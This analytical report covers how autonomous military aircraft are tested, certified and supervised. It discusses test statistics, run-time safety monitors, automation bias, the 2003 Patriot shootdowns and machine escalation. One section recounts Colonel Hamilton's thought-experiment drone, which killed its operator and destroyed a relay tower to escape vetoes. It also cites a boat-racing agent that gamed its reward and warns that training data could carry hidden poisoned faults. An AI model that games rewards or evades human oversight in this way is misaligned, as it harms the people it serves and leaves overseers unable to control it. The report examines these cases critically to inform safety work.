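Officials who review an autonomous weapon need evidence that it works, which engineers produce through verification and validation. Verification shows that a system meets its specification, and validation shows that the specification fits the job. A drone designed to stay below 5,000 metres passes verification if it always does so, but it fails validation if its missions require it to fly at 6,000. Certification is the formal decision that the evidence is good enough for the system to enter service.

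Technology Horizons, Dahm's 2010 report for the US Air Force, called the lack of ways to establish certifiable trust "the single greatest technical barrier" to using more autonomy. Engineers already knew how to build systems far more autonomous than those in service. But a highly adaptable system could receive so many different inputs that they could test only an insignificant fraction of them. With the methods of the time, they could certify such a system only for fairly trivial uses. Dahm thought it reasonable to expect reliable methods within about a decade if the Air Force put more research into the problem.

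### Too many states to test

Suppose a drone's software receives 100 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether its radar has found an aircraft or whether its fuel is low. These inputs can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Most real inputs are numbers with many possible values, and the right response may also depend on what happened a moment earlier, so a real system has far more cases to test.

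Software can have a huge number of possible inputs and still be testable. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 10³⁸, but engineers can read it and see that it treats all ordinary numbers alike, so they test a few typical cases and the extremes. They can't do this reliably with a large neural network, which may recognise a missile launcher in one picture and miss it in another that looks almost the same to a person. Endsley wrote in the US Air Force's Autonomous Horizons that it would be hard to find the boundaries between inputs a system handles correctly and those it doesn't, and that the techniques of 2015 were "generally insufficient" for validating systems that learn.

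### The rule of three

Testers can run the system for a long time and count its failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5 percent when λ*T* is about 3. Testers who see no failures in *T* hours can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/*T*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

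| Test hours without a failure | What they show with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | Less than one failure in 100 hours |
| 3,000 | Less than one in 1,000 hours |
| 3 million | Less than one in a million hours |
| 3 billion | Less than one in a billion hours, the usual limit for catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems |

One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for 342 years to log three million flight hours. A fleet of 150 aircraft, each flying 20 hours a month, would need 83 years. If the system failed once during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

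A combat drone doesn't have to be as reliable as an airliner. A cheap drone that crashes once in 100 hours over the sea may still be worth having, and 300 hours of testing could be enough to show this. Showing that a drone is safe enough to fly beside crewed fighters or choose targets near civilians would take a discouraging number of test hours. These estimates also assume that testing resembles real use. A million hours of undisturbed flight over Nevada would be weak evidence of how the drone would perform in a war where the enemy jams its sensors and studies its behavior.

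### Simulation

Simulation is the obvious way to collect more flight hours. A thousand computers, each simulating flight at 100 times normal speed, would accumulate three million flight hours in 30 hours.

Simulated hours only measure how often the software fails in the simulator. Suppose the real aircraft meets a kind of icing that always makes it crash once every 10,000 hours, and nobody has put this icing in the simulator. The simulated record could be perfect while the real aircraft crashed 100 times as often as the one-in-a-million limit allows. The X-62A handled differently from its simulation, and its engineers then had to change much of their software.

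Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for estimating how rare they are. In adaptive stress testing, a second program controls things like the weather and the other aircraft, and learns to cause a failure in the most plausible way. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that researchers have applied this method to airborne collision avoidance. The method can find rare failures much faster than random trials. But if it finds none, testers can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate, because the trials were not a random sample of flights.

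### Proof for small components

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including those nobody would think to test. Researchers have tried this on small neural networks that advise an aircraft on how to avoid another. They might check, for example, that the network always advises a hard right turn when the other aircraft is close and approaching from the left.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this work. An early tool, Reluplex, could check ten such properties, but its computing time grew exponentially with the size of the network. A later comparison of methods for collision avoidance found no tool that was both complete (always able to settle the question) and able to handle large networks.

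Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center avoided the problem with a different design. The collision-avoidance system they studied takes its advice from a table that is too big for the memory of current aircraft computers. They trained a network to reproduce a simplified version of the table and then checked every entry. The best networks got at least 97 percent right. The engineers stored the remaining entries in a small separate table, which the computer checks before it uses the network. The combined system gives the right answer for every entry, and for horizontal turns it takes up almost 1,000 times less space than the original table.

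The guarantee covers only the listed entries, not the values between them. The horizontal version also assumes that both aircraft fly at one fixed speed, and the tables for the full system would be up to 10,000 times larger. More importantly, the method needs a table of right answers, and nobody has one for air combat, where the right move depends on what an opponent is trying to do.

Dahm's ten-year forecast was too optimistic. In their review, Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted machine learning into conventional aviation safety processes only for some less critical functions, such as reading runway signs. More critical functions need new methods, and no single method has been enough for all of them.

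### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also use run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor takes control when a complex system is about to break a safety limit. The complex software can then remain unproven, but engineers have to certify the monitor and its backup manoeuvre, which are much smaller.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the best-known example in service, though it supervises a human pilot. Popular Science described a flight over Nevada in which an F-16 pilot, alone in the aircraft, passed out from high g-forces. The system took over when the jet was about 2,600 feet up, or 790 metres. With assumed figures for the dive, the rescue would go like this:

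1. The jet is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second, so it loses 177 metres of height every second. It will hit the ground in about 4.5 seconds.
2. The monitor compares the jet's path with a digital map of the terrain and keeps calculating whether a recovery would still work.
3. Rolling the wings level takes one second and costs 177 metres. Pulling up at 5 g costs another 450. The jet would clear the ground by about 165 metres.
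4. If the monitor waited one more second, the same recovery would end in the ground. It therefore takes over, rolls the jet level and pulls up.

The monitor would respond the same way whatever caused the jet to dive, including when the pilot is awake but disoriented or a faulty AI agent is flying. It is also important that the monitor acts so late, because pilots often fly low on purpose and would soon switch off a system that interrupted them too early.

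By autumn 2010 the Air Force had completed 103 test flights, in which the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System pulled the aircraft up 1,670 times without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the rule of three, this shows a failure rate below about one in 550 recoveries, if the tests were typical of real emergencies. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, presumably from a later count. The laboratory also estimates that three-quarters of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes.

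The US Navy is also set to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel will soon add it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Two incidents in Taiwan, whose older F-16s don't have Auto GCAS yet, show its value and its limits. In December 2025 a pilot passed out and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before another pilot's radio calls woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026). Auto GCAS was built for this kind of emergency. In January 2026 another pilot disappeared off the east coast after reporting a fault in his mission computer. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* reported that he could no longer see his flight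 path or altitude. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS can't work if that computer has failed, because it relies on the computer's data. A monitor is much less useful if the same fault can disable both it and the system it supervises.

### A monitor that shares control

Auto GCAS takes full control, which suits an unconscious pilot but would disrupt an aircraft fighting close to its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual approach on the X-62A in September 2024. Their monitor, Guardrails, repeatedly calculates what would happen if the jet immediately began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It gives that manoeuvre a share λ = e^(−β*h*) of the control, where *h* is the safety margin left during the turn and β sets how sharply control shifts. The pilot keeps the rest. With β at 1, the backup manoeuvre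 gets 5 percent of the control at a margin of 3, 37 percent at a margin of 1, and all of it at a margin of zero.

In one test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, an invisible boundary that the jet must not cross. About 25 seconds into the recording, the monitor's commands began to differ clearly from the pilot's, and the monitor banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll the jet across the boundary, but the monitor had almost full control by then, and the jet stayed inside.

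The system passed all 14 tests, which combined the geofence with limits on altitude and g-force. By the rule of three, 14 successes only show a failure rate below about one in five, so the case for Guardrails depends mainly on its mathematical proof. But the proof applies to a simplified model of the aircraft that ignores wind, and the real jet exceeded its g limits by fractions of a g because its controls responded in more complicated ways than the model assumed. The monitor also began to intervene well above the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. Singletary runs a company that sells such safety software, though the paper describes these faults openly.

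Guardrails could supervise an AI agent in the same way, because the proof doesn't depend on the source of the commands. However, run-time assurance works only if engineers can express the limit as something the aircraft can measure and there is a safe action to fall back on. Height above the ground meets both conditions. A rule against attacking ambulances fails the first, because a monitor that could reliably recognise ambulances would be as hard to certify as the targeting software. There may also be no safe action to fall back on. Holding fire is usually safe, but not when a drone is protecting a crewed aircraft from an incoming missile.

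### Colonel Hamilton's drone

A monitor also can't correct a badly chosen goal. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes vetoed an attack, which cost the drone points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the vetoes. Hamilton later said that the story was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

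News outlets reported this as something that had happened in a simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken. The story was a thought experiment, and the Air Force had never run it, though he considered the outcome plausible. It is therefore no evidence of how any drone has behaved, but it does illustrate how a penalty can fail to fix a bad goal. Suppose there are ten sites worth ten points each, and the operator vetoes four attacks:

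| What the drone does | Points at first | Points after a 50-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator and attacks all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower and attacks all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

A drone that destroyed the tower would pass verification because it maximised its points as specified, but it would fail validation because the points did not represent what its commanders wanted.

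The story depends on an odd design in which the drone may attack unless someone stops it. If each attack needed a coded approval, destroying the tower would leave the drone unable to earn points. An agent would also have to discover these tricks in training, so the simulator would have to let it attack its own side. Requiring approval doesn't remove the problem entirely, because an agent rewarded for approved attacks might learn to present doubtful targets in whatever way gets the most approvals.

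Agents have exploited badly chosen rewards in harmless settings. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained one to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent went round in circles hitting the same few targets and never finished the race.

Testers also have to decide whether a surprising action is a fault. A test pilot wrote in War on the Rocks that an autonomous aircraft's behaviour can be both correct and unexpected. On the autonomy software's first live flight aboard one of the Air Force's new drones, it only had to hold a speed and altitude inside an area on a map. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot overrode it in case another unexpected turn caused a collision. That task was simple and an expert was on call, but in combat the person supervising may have only seconds to tell whether an odd turn is a mistake or a good way to escape a missile.

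The pilot wants the Air Force to rate tasks by how hard they are for the software. For instance, an agent trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt to a different mission more easily than to an area with a different shape. Testers who judged difficulty by human standards could easily miss this.

### Testing after every update

Air Force testing has traditionally ended after two stages. Developmental tests check whether an aircraft meets its technical specification, and operational tests then check whether ordinary crews can use it in realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study requested by the Air Force, concluded that this sequence doesn't work for AI because the software keeps changing after it enters service.

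The study's committee was certain that AI models in service would meet conditions missing from their training data. Someone therefore has to notice when a model starts to behave differently, collect the data that caused it, retrain the model, and test it on both the old conditions and the new ones. Retesting on the old conditions matters because an update that helps software recognise vehicles in snow could make it worse at recognising them in sand.

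Civilian car companies already work roughly this way, but they can usually rely on a fast data connection. The National Academies pointed out that a forward air base may not have one during a war, so it might need its own computers and people who know how to retrain and retest models there. The aircraft would also have to record suitable data, which designers must plan for before they build it.

Each update also makes earlier test hours less useful. If the fleet of 150 aircraft received new software every month, each version would fly only 3,000 hours. Even with no failures, those hours would show only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 hours, not one in a million. Keeping mission software separate from flight software lets engineers carry over some evidence between versions. But retraining a neural network can change any part of its behaviour, so they still have to repeat many of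 the tests on the mission software.

Software that kept learning in flight would be even harder to test. Endsley asked in 2015 how the Air Force would keep aircraft consistent if each learned different lessons. Freezing the software between updates solves this, but then it can't adapt to a new enemy tactic until the next update.

In 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and that its projects mostly improvised. Neither the officer in Hamilton's post nor anyone else below the service's top leaders had the authority to change this across the force. The committee recommended putting a senior official in charge and creating a team to attack the service's AI systems. It also warned that an enemy could plant hidden faults in training data, some of which the best available tests might not detect until something triggered them.

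Testing is also harder because the companies that build the systems are separate from the government testers. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argued that this separation makes many of the test methods AI researchers have developed inadequate for Pentagon programmes. Testers can't use a method that needs the training data, for example, if the company won't share that data. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also reduced the Pentagon's own capacity by ordering cuts that left its independent office for operational testing with 46 people, about half as many as before.

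### Whether rivals gain by skipping certification

Dahm worried that rivals could gain an advantage by skipping certification. In the US Air Force's Technology Horizons, he proposed that the service lead research into verification rather than lower its standards.

Delaying a working safety system leaves pilots without its protection. Auto GCAS finished its tests in 2010, but the Air Force Research Laboratory counts its rescues only from 2014. A former Taiwanese test pilot told NOWnews that fitting it sooner might have prevented several of the country's crashes. But much of the delay in Taiwan came from having to connect the system to the analogue flight controls of older jets, not from paperwork. A rival that skipped certification would still have to do that kind of work.

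The rival would also suffer from the faults that testing would have found. Suppose that in 100 missions a cautious air force's drones destroy 20 enemy aircraft and one friendly aircraft, while a less cautious rival's drones act more freely and destroy 30 enemy aircraft and eight friendly ones. The rival does better if each friendly loss cancels out fewer than about 1.4 enemy aircraft. It leads by 22 to 19 if each loss cancels out one, and trails by 14 to 18 if each cancels out two.

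Weapons that have passed extensive tests can still hit the wrong target, as when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003. After a similar accident, an air force might have to ground every aircraft that ran the same software. An enemy who discovered the fault first could trigger it deliberately.

Skipping certification is therefore most plausibly an advantage for cheap drones that attack well away from friendly forces and civilians, where a failure wastes little more than the drone. An advantage is least plausible for an uncrewed fighter that carries live missiles beside crewed jets, as the US Air Force intends its Collaborative Combat Aircraft to do. If one shot down the pilot it was meant to protect, other pilots would probably refuse to fly with the others like it.

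## Human supervision of fast systems

Engineers can't test an autonomous aircraft in every situation it might meet, so most of the forecasts rely on a person to catch what the tests missed. In the Flight Plan, the US Air Force expected airmen on the loop to override a machine instantaneously. But a supervisor first has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide whether to step in, and send an order that arrives in time. Each step takes seconds, and watching a machine that usually works makes people slower at the first two.

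### How supervisors lose track

Mica Endsley devoted much of the US Air Force's Autonomous Horizons to situation awareness, which is perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. For example, a supervisor might see a drone turn north, understand that it is avoiding a radar and predict that it will cross another drone's path in 30 seconds.

Endsley gave three reasons why automation erodes this awareness. Displays often show too little of what the machine is doing, attention can slip after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring, and people take in less when they watch than when they act. For example, a pilot who chose the last three turns knows why the aircraft is heading north, while a supervisor has to work it out. Endsley attributed many aviation accidents to pilots losing this awareness and being unable to step in soon enough.

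Supervisors also struggle to trust a machine the right amount. Endsley noted that people lose trust quickly after a failure and regain it slowly. A crew might therefore check the machine too little for months and then, after one failure, start overriding it even when it is right.

More reliable automation can make this worse. Endsley later described an "automation conundrum", in which supervisors become less ready to take over as automation becomes more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that supports part of this. The review found that people followed bad advice more often when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), earlier research found that even experts lost their vigilance when automation was reliably right, and recovered it when reliability varied.

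A more reliable system can still be safer when its supervisor catches a smaller share of its failures. Suppose one system fails in 1 percent of missions and its supervisor catches 80 percent of the failures. A better system fails in only 0.01 percent, but its supervisor has grown used to success and catches just 20 percent. Uncaught failures still fall from 0.2 percent of missions to 0.008 percent. But a planner who assumed that the supervisor would still catch 80 percent would expect 0.002 percent, a quarter of the actual rate.

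A National Academies committee chaired by Endsley concluded in 2022 that people would need to manage AI in complex and novel situations for the foreseeable future. That leaves people to handle the hardest cases with little recent practice.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Most experiments measure only the first kind of error.

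In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

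In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public did so in 9 percent. Those are percentages of all trials, including those with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also sensibly took testing into account, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been through extensive testing as when it was still in testing.

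Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure appears to include trials in which people's first answer was already right and they had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence that they distrusted the machine.

Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close replica of an AI system for military targeting. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), its two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found aversion to the algorithm instead of automation bias. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when expected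 collateral damage was high. Giving participants more detail removed the difference. Shereshevsky, who helped run the study, warns against relying too much on a single experiment.

Automation bias seems to depend heavily on the task and the people doing it. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and no bias in four others. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did their own kind of work.

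Expertise doesn't always protect people from being misled by wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

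*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a 2025 experiment on detecting undersea threats. Software that pointed out possible targets did not help people who were alert. As people tired, their performance with the software held up, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

These results are fairly encouraging for a person in the loop, whom the machine prompts for a decision. They provide much less evidence about a person on the loop, who has to notice a problem without being prompted, perhaps hours into a quiet shift. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure such failures to notice.

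### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Evidence from the US Army's Patriot air-defence system is stronger because its crews had to make such decisions in a war. Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traced Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are much more likely. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, wrote that early guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army became overconfident in it and later reduced its crews' experience and training.

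At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. Britain's Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) identified several causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The descending Tornado met them.
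- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered a coded radio challenge, had a fault. It had probably lost power without warning the aircrew.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so they could not see the wider picture.
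- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. American investigators concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

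The Ministry of Defence described the battery as "autonomous", meaning that the crew were operating without full contact with headquarters. In its account, the crew, not the computer, launched the missile. A minute is a long time for a machine-speed decision, but it wasn't enough for the crew to check the system, because almost everything they knew came from it.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot missile's seeker picked up a US Navy F-18 instead.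 The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed, as UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reported.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The safeguard was badly designed, since the same order both prepared the launchers and allowed them to fire.

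The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot had engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot also shot down two coalition aircraft, roughly one for every 20,000 sorties, so a crew could watch thousands of aircraft pass safely and conclude that the system was never wrong. But those two mistakes made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements, and that much higher error rate was the relevant one for judging a proposed engagement.

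The inquiries led to some changes. The Ministry of Defence recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of the transponder after take-off. The Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's main actions. The Army began training crews on similar incidents and teaching them to question the computer's classifications.

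After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot to fire only with its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the restriction largely removed Patriot from the war. Fortunately, no more missiles came. One general had described the crews' job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 2017 Hawley reported that similar restrictions on firing were still in place, that training was not much longer, and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script.

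### How many aircraft one person can supervise

If a drone can run by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, it takes up 20 of every 80 seconds of an operator's time, so one person can handle 80 / 20 = 4 drones. In general, if a machine can run alone for *A* seconds and then needs *B* seconds of attention, one person can supervise at most *A*/*B* + 1 of them.

Four drones is an upper limit because it assumes that no two need attention at once. If they need attention at random times, two or more will need it at once about 26 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent if there are only two drones. Switching also takes time. If the supervisor needs five extra seconds to recall what each drone was doing, the limit drops to 85 / 25 = 3.4, or three drones in practice.

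A pilot alone in a fighter also has to fly it. Proposals for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, according to Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention at a time, this is how long it must run alone in between:

| Drones per pilot | If the pilot does nothing else | If flying takes half the pilot's time |
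|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 4 | 60 seconds | 140 seconds |
| 8 | 140 seconds | 300 seconds |

A drone on a quiet patrol can easily go five minutes without its pilot's attention, but most air fights would be over by then. A pilot can therefore supervise fewer drones in combat, when the drones' decisions matter most.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, said on 1 December 2026 that connecting all the sensors and drones could end up "drowning people in the data". He wanted decisions to be as intuitive for the pilot as using a phone, which hides complicated electronics behind a simple screen. But he also wanted the decision loop to move at "light speed" compared with everything around it. A better display might cut a review from 20 seconds to ten, but a light-speed loop would leave no time for even the simplest review.

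The limit is stricter for weapons. Suppose three drones each propose an attack at the same moment and will fire in ten seconds unless their supervisor objects. If a review takes eight seconds, the supervisor can finish only one. Endsley noted that remote control can involve lags of two seconds or more, which would use up the remaining time. If the supervisor also took three seconds to notice the first proposal, they could not finish reviewing any of them before the drones fired.

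The default can matter more than the presence of a supervisor. If the system treats the supervisor's silence as consent, the other two attacks go ahead without review. If it treats silence as refusal, neither goes ahead, and the drones may lose their targets.

The same problem can build up over days. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 in a day. At half an hour per target, reviewing the targets people found would take 50 hours a year, while reviewing the system's would take 25 hours a day. Shereshevsky argues that even if every target is lawful, having so many may lead armed forces to attack many that they would once have left alone.

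### Behaviour that is unexpected and correct

Even a supervisor with enough time has to be able to recognise a mistake. The test pilot who described an autonomous aircraft's odd turn in War on the Rocks compared supervising to handling a dog. Conventional aircraft manuals treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, but that could be the wrong response to an autonomous aircraft. For instance, if someone closed one corner of a drone's patrol area, the drone might cut across the area to cover more ground instead of following the new edge.

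Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for Collaborative Combat Aircraft. A pilot who reviewed them argues that airmen still need a separate "agent manual" that teaches them to judge whether a machine's surprising behavior is clever or a malfunction. This manual would cover all aircraft that share the same control software, express risks as probabilities and account for how much attention the operator can spare. The pilot thinks that telling crews to expect the unexpected would be too vague, and that the Pentagon's directive is the wrong place for this much detail.

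Supervisors need good judgment about which of a drone's unexpected moves to override. Suppose a drone surprises its supervisor 20 times, and 18 of the surprises are useful while two are dangerous. A supervisor who overrides them all loses the 18 useful moves. One who judges each move correctly 80 percent of the time stops, on average, 1.6 dangerous moves but also 3.6 useful ones. This is better than never intervening only if a dangerous move does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a useful one does good. A near-collision probably meets that threshold, but an inefficient route may not.

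The manual would be more useful for training and planning than in the middle of a fight, when nobody can look up a probability.

### Which remedies help

Limits set before the mission are the most dependable safeguard for very fast decisions, because they don't need the supervisor to react. As with run-time assurance, the machine has to be able to measure what is being limited, which is easy for position, time or the number of shots fired. A rule that Patriot could fire only at missiles would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer had classified it as one, but a protected corridor might have if the battery had known the corridor's location. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions that make autonomy necessary are also those in which no person is available to correct it. Limits set beforehand may be the only human control in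 those conditions.

Simpler displays can save seconds and prevent confusion. Endsley recommended having few modes, making the current one obvious, and showing what the machine will do next and how confident it is. A warning that the launchers would fire as soon as they were ready might have saved the F-18. But a display can also be too simple. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes between choosing badly among several visible targets and never seeing the alternatives because the software has already removed them. A supervisor who sees only one target and an "approve" button can't correct the second kind of error.

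When people have more time than a ten-second veto allows, software can let them decide first and then point out problems with their plan. Endsley reported that this works much better than giving them a recommendation, because it doesn't bias them towards the computer's answer. It would suit the battle managers in the DASH experiments, though it would lose some of the speed that the Air Force wants from them.

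Giving each person fewer aircraft makes supervision easier but reduces the manpower savings that helped justify autonomy. The Air Force eventually wants roughly 1,000 Collaborative Combat Aircraft. If all of them flew at once, they would need 125 supervisors if each person handled eight drones and 500 if each handled two. Smaller workloads also would not prevent boredom, and a person supervising one very reliable drone may pay less attention than a person supervising three.

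Slowing engagements is the most direct way to make a supervisor's veto effective. If the three drones waited 24 seconds instead of ten, the supervisor could review all three attacks. That delay may be acceptable at long range, where the decision to fire can take a minute, but not when a missile is four seconds away. Hawley accepts that Patriot needs its automatic mode against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm people trying to approve each shot. In that case, the supervisor's most important decisions are when to turn the automatic mode on and off.

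## Escalation when opposing systems react to each other

A commander who turns off an automatic mode controls only one side's machines. The opponent may have automatic systems too, and each side's systems will react to the other's. Two systems that both work as designed can then produce a fight that neither side's commanders chose. Suppose two rivals, Blue and Red, fly armed drones near a disputed island:

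1. A Blue drone points its radar at a Red drone to avoid a collision.
2. Red's software can't tell this from preparation for an attack, so it jams the radar.
3. Blue's software treats jamming as hostile and calls in three more drones.
4. Red's rules let its drones fire on any group of four that comes within 20 kilometres, and they fire.

Commanders approved all of these rules, and each is fairly reasonable on its own. Tests might not reveal the danger, because Red keeps its rules secret and Blue can only test its drones against a guess at Red's rules.

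### How small replies add up

Such an exchange could grow quickly even if each reply is only slightly stronger than the last. Suppose each side answers the other's last move with one 1.1 times as strong, measured by jamming power, for example. If Blue starts at 1, Red answers with 1.1 and Blue with 1.21. After 20 replies, intensity is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 times its starting level. If each reply takes a second, the exchange takes 20 seconds and may be over before anyone has told a commander.

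Escalation can occur even if neither side wants to outdo the other. If both try to match each other's moves exactly but overestimate them by 10 percent, each response will be 10 percent larger than the move it answers. Cautious designers might well build in such an error, because underestimating an attack usually seems more dangerous than overestimating one. The first move could also be a mistake, such as a response to a false radar echo.

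More generally, if Blue responds to Red's last move with *a* times its intensity, and Red responds to Blue's with *b* times its intensity, each round multiplies the intensity by *ab*. The exchange escalates if *ab* is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1.

| Rules | Intensity after ten rounds | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides answer with 1.1 times the last move | 6.7 | 20 seconds |
| Both answer with 1.1 times, but neither may go above 2 | 2 | 20 seconds |
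| Both answer with 1.1 times, but wait a minute before each reply | 6.7 | 20 minutes |
| Blue answers with 1.1 times, Red with 0.8 times | 0.28 | 20 seconds |

One side can stop the growth by itself. In the last row, Red's weaker replies end the exchange even though Blue still answers every move with a stronger one. A cap on one side also stops the growth. If only Blue has a limit of 2, Red settles at 2.2. Blue must then accept being slightly outmatched, and its commanders may refuse if they expect Red to take advantage.

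A delay before each reply gives people time to stop the escalation, though it won't end the escalation by itself. If both sides wait a minute before each reply, a commander who hears about the exchange after five minutes will find it only 1.6 times as intense as at the start.

Real fights escalate less smoothly than this. Forces run out of missiles, one side may give up, and the first shot at a crewed aircraft can matter more than a large increase in jamming. An opponent might also keep attacking during a delay instead of waiting for its turn.

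### The flash crash and the "flash war"

Something like this happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 600 points in five minutes, which took its loss for the day to almost 1,000 points, or 9 percent. It regained most of the 600 points within about 20 minutes.

American regulators traced the "flash crash" partly to an investment company's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts. Every minute, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and began quickly reselling them to each other. At one point they traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but increased their total holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the investment company's program sold faster. Researchers have disputed how much that program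 mattered, and prosecutors later charged a London trader whose deceptive orders, they said, had contributed to the crash.

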